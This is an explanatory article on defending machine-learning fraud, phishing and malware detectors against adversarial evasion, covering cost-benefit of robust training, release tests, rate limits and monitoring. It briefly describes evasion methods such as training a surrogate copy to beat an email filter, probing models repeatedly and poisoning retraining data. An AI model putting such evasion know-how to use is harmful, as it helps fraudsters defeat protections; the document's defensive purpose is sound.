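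The identity-checking service ID.me has had similar cases. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences through its checks in 2022, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Vassilev and colleagues contrast such cases with researchers' demonstrations, which used more technical methods but didn't lead to real-world attacks. One team evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy of the model and using what they learned from it to attack the original.

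Real attackers may sometimes use optimisation without it appearing in this evidence, because the phishing sample excluded the detector's confident mistakes and attack records generally include only attacks that somebody noticed.

A company can use the evidence to decide what to test first. For a phishing detector, the first tests would be invariance tests for cropping, masking and blurring.

### When robust training is worth its cost

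In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that many of these threats don't justify a robust model. Robust training is expensive and usually lowers accuracy, while the attack may be unlikely or easier to stop by other means. They accept that some systems need robust models.

A rough calculation shows how a bank might decide. Suppose it scores 10 million payments a year, and that a robust model would make two kinds of extra mistake:

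- It would block 10,000 more honest payments, at a cost of €5 each.
- It would miss 200 more ordinary frauds, at a cost of €400 each.

The extra mistakes cost €130,000 a year. If the robust model stops half of the evasions that would beat the ordinary one, and each successful evasion costs €400, the number of evasions at which it pays for itself is

130,000 / (0.5 × 400) = 650 a year

With 50 evasions a year, the bank should keep the ordinary model. These figures are made up, but a bank can estimate its own from past fraud and a trial of both models.

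The number of evasions is the weak point in this calculation, because last year's count is a poor forecast when outsiders can probe the system as often as they like. A fraudster who finds a trick that works will repeat it and may sell it, so a bank could go from no evasions to 650 within a week.

Repeated attempts also make an attacker more likely to succeed against the robust model. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success against the ordinary model and a 10% chance against the robust one. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

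| Model | 10 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 49% |
| Robust | 65% | 27% |

Limiting the attacker to three attempts helps more than robust training, and the two together help most. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chance of succeeding within ten attempts is probably higher than shown.

Raff and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where the defender controls access, or where outsiders can't influence the inputs. Adversarial examples pose little risk to a model that predicts when a bank's cash machines need repair.

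The argument is much weaker for antivirus software. A malware author can often install the product on his own computer and test new files against it there, where the vendor can't limit his attempts. The model itself then has to resist attack, which makes robust training or a monotone model easier to justify. Microsoft runs monotone models alongside ordinary ones, which avoids having to choose between robustness and detection.

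### A sequence for releasing a model

The order of work matters because a team that writes its tests after training will tend to write tests that the model passes. For a fraud or malware model, a sensible sequence is:

1. **State the threat.** List every input, who controls it, and what it costs an attacker to change.
2. **Write the tests.** Each input that should not matter gets an invariance test, and each input with a clear direction gets a directional test. Keep some whole classes of tests away from the people who train the model.
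3. **Set pass marks.** Decide how many lost flags are acceptable, how much an evasion must cost, and how many false alarms customers will tolerate. None of the provisions above supplies a number, and ETSI leaves out how to verify that a company has met them.
4. **Train.** Start with an ordinary model and remove features that an attacker can change cheaply. Then try monotone constraints or adversarial training, and keep whichever version passes at the lowest cost in accuracy.
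5. **Attack the finished model.** Use attacks that know about the defence and produce inputs that could really exist. Include at least one that doesn't need gradients. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills (provision 5.2.5-2.1).
6. **Block the release if a test fails.** An automated check should stop the release, and a named person should have to sign any exception. Keep the previous version ready in case the new one does badly in use.
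7. **Repeat after every retraining.** Provision 5.4.1-2 treats a major update as a new model. ETSI also advises another look at evasion after a change of features or detection thresholds, which can open a gap even if the weights stay the same.

The bank's formula is s = 2a − b + 0.5c + 0.3d. Suppose, for example, the bank decides that no payment's flag may depend on the device code, d, and that getting the sample payment through must cost a fraudster at least €350. It runs the device test on the five payments used earlier, then compares the original formula with one that leaves out d.

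| Check | Pass mark | With d | Without d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that change when only the device changes | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Scores that move the wrong way when a, b or c changes | None | None | None |
| Cheapest way to get the sample payment through | €350 | €290 | €390 |

The original formula fails two of the three checks. Removing one input fixes both failures without adversarial training. The bank would still have to refit the other weights, run the checks on thousands of payments, and confirm that the new model catches enough ordinary fraud.

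ETSI warns that a system must not recognise the adversarial examples used in testing and treat them differently from normal inputs. With a fixed set of release tests, this can happen unintentionally if last year's test cases end up in this year's training data. The team should therefore generate some new attacks for each release.

Test results also help the system's operator. In ETSI's fraud example, the developer tells the operator that the model rejects fewer evasion attacks when the payment goes to a vendor the customer has used before. The operator could then add a rule for large payments to familiar vendors, which would take far less time than retraining the model.

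### Access control, rate limits and monitoring

An attacker who gets a copy of the model can test attacks on it in private, so the first step is to restrict the weights, training data and exact scores to people who need them. For the fraud detector, ETSI suggests replacing detailed results with broad risk levels. The bank can't hide everything, though, because a fraudster always learns whether his payment went through, and some black-box attacks need only that final decision.

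Rate limits slow such attacks. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, recommends one limit for each user and another for all users combined. If the bank allows each account five declined payments a day, an attack that needs 1,000 will take 200 days from one account. The combined limit can slow an attacker with 200 stolen accounts, who could otherwise finish in a day.

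OWASP names real-time fraud detection as a possible exception to rate limits, since a bank can't leave payments unscored when traffic is heavy. The bank can score every payment and ask for a phone call or a second proof of identity after several refusals. This slows down a fraudster probing the model, and most honest customers won't notice it.

Monitoring has to deal with attacks that nobody thought to test for. AESIA recommends keeping a history of inputs and raising an alarm when several are extremely close to one another. A fraudster who lowers a payment by a few euros at a time would produce this pattern. The response can escalate from recording the inputs to notifying staff to blocking the source. OWASP warns that aggressive responses will also disrupt legitimate use.

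In one of ETSI's examples, a 20% spike in fraud signals triggers an investigation. This trigger could catch a poisoned or faulty model, but it would miss a successful evasion, which produces fewer fraud signals than usual. To find evasions, the bank has to check payments it did not flag.

Checking unflagged payments purely at random is inefficient. If 1 in 10,000 of them is an evasion, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 90% of the time. Analysts will find more evasions by looking at payments just below the threshold and at accounts with recent refusals. They should still check some payments at random, because a skilled attacker will aim for a score well below the threshold.

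Confirmed evasions make good test cases and training data. But if the bank retrains automatically on whatever its customers send, a fraudster can deliberately feed the model misleading payments, so someone should confirm the labels before the next round of training.
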